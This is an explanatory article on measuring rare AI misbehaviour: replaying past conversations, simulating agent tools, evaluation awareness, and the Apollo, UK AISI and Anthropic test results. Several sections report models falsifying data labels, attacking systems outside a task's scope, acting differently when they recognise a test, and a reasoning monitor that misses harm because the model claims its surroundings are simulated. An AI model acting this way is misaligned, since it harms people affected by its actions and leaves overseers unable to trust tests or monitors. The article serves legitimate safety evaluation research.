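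New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common for the audit to find them reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, this gives a threshold of about 1 in 35,000, or 20 expected cases. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

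The assumption that the audit catches everything that appears ten times has barely been tested. The only new misbehaviour OpenAI knows of from these releases is the calculator behaviour, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, but the behaviour was fairly common.

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures, but say it wouldn't help if the failure depends on a new ability or tool that the old conversations never involved.

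### Where the errors came from

The predictions could be wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 different things, or because the replay worked differently from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the predictions would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at worst.

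Old conversations were also useful. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which are available to outside evaluators. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the better of two models could be identified from the WildChat results 63.9% of the time.

This is encouraging for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, at least between similar models in one product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. Releasing a more capable agent, such as Claude Mythos Preview, can bring such a change.

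### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, OpenAI gives that model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

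Williams and colleagues tested how realistic the simulations were on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They showed a language model acting as judge a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In the later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate for Astra was 42.6%, so the judge could sometimes tell the two versions apart.

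*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes similar simulations of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. Imitation tools replace any tool that changes data, so the simulations can't test what happens to stored data or other systems after the agent acts. Severe agent failures often involve these effects. A simulated deletion can show that the agent tried to delete something, but not how much damage the deletion would have caused.

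### Models that recognise a test

A test can copy real tasks closely and still give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name made the conventional tests recognisable.

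The simulated coding tasks were less convincing for newer models. OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's task records and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several different models did that work, so the comparison is rough.

Astra's reduction in serious flags was still about 57% on the tasks where neither model showed this awareness. Astra showed it on about 5,200 of the 54,218 tasks. If good behaviour on those tasks explained the whole improvement, Astra would otherwise have received about 39 more serious flags on them. That is a rate of 0.75%, about 11 times its rate on the other tasks, which seems unlikely.

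This calculation covers only the awareness of being tested that a model writes down. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models also represent the difference between tests and real use internally, where a simple classifier can detect it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning, which adds to that concern.

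Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. Apollo concluded that, given the high test awareness and short testing period, these low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

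The possible size of the effect depends on how often the model recognises the test. If it never misbehaves when it does, and it recognises a share a of the runs, then the rate in the other runs is

p / (1 − a),

where p is the measured rate. Had Astra recognised half of the runs in the labelling task, its rate in the rest would have been about 0.34% instead of 0.17%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. To hide a rate as high as Sol's 36%, Astra would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs. Apollo could see only the awareness that Astra wrote down, so its data can't exclude this, although such a high share would be surprising.

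Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. But a model that decides its surroundings are fake may instead conclude that harmful actions don't matter, and a simulation would then overstate the rate of harmful behaviour in real use.

### How conditions change the rate

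The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Astra would attack outside systems during simulated cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another language model simulated all the responses, so no real system was at risk. One version of the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, while another ruled it out more explicitly.

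| Test of Astra | Condition | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, attacks outside the exercise | Instructions silent about the internet | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9% to 15% |
| UK AISI, attacks outside the exercise | Internet ruled out more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Apollo, false data labels | Ordinary prompt | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
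| Apollo, false data labels | Harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.02% |

In both tests, the intervals for the two conditions are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. A few sentences in the prompt changed the rate by a factor of 30 in UK AISI's test and by a factor of at least 5 in Apollo's. An evaluator who used only one version of the instructions would have published a fairly precise rate that was badly wrong for the other version.

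Estimating Astra's rate on real tasks of this kind also requires knowing how often people leave the limits unstated, which the 999 runs don't measure. UK AISI's figures would imply a rate of about 0.5% if people left them unstated in 1% of tasks, and about 6% if they did so in half.

It is also unclear how much Astra's beliefs about the simulation affected these results. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside systems only when it had recognized they were fake, the 12% would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. UK AISI is running further experiments on this.

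The choice of tasks can reverse the comparison between models. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in its simulations, Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. But on OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both results could be correct, because the simulations were designed to tempt the model, while the replayed tasks came from ordinary office work. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, argues against drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks. OpenAI describes the replay mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

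An instruction's position can matter as much as its wording. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The researchers replayed parts of one incident and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. A test that replays only one turn after such an instruction would therefore greatly overstate how well the instruction works in a long task.

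### Searching 481 million transcripts

Those incidents happened because a mistake in the test setup left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were not. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth incident in another set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed.

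Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. A random sample of 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's targeted scan of that many transcripts found three of the four incidents, so choosing where to look was far more effective than random sampling. But the fourth incident was in a group that Anthropic hadn't included, so rescanning the original 141,000 could not have found it. A random sample would need to contain 95% of all 481 million transcripts to have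 a 95% chance of including one particular run.

A wide search must also recognise the failures it covers. The search found all four known incidents, but that is weak evidence of its sensitivity. Even if the incidents were a random sample of all such failures, a search that caught only 47% of them would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would probably have missed the most serious incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as harming no one. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with this reasoning included and about 50% without it.

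Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of failures this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated such an exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third.

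A failure can therefore be extremely rare across all of a model's work but common under one unusual condition, so a hundred tests under that condition would reveal it when a million ordinary ones might not. The 82% probably overestimates the rate in real exercises, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise after release but thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use.

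An evaluator could search for unusual conditions, as Anthropic's initial scan did, since finding signs of internet access is easier than judging whether a model did something wrong. The evaluator could then use targeted sampling to estimate the failure rate under each condition. Anthropic is extending its tests to cover impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and several agents working together. Past transcripts don't include conditions that have never occurred, so the evaluator has to think of those.
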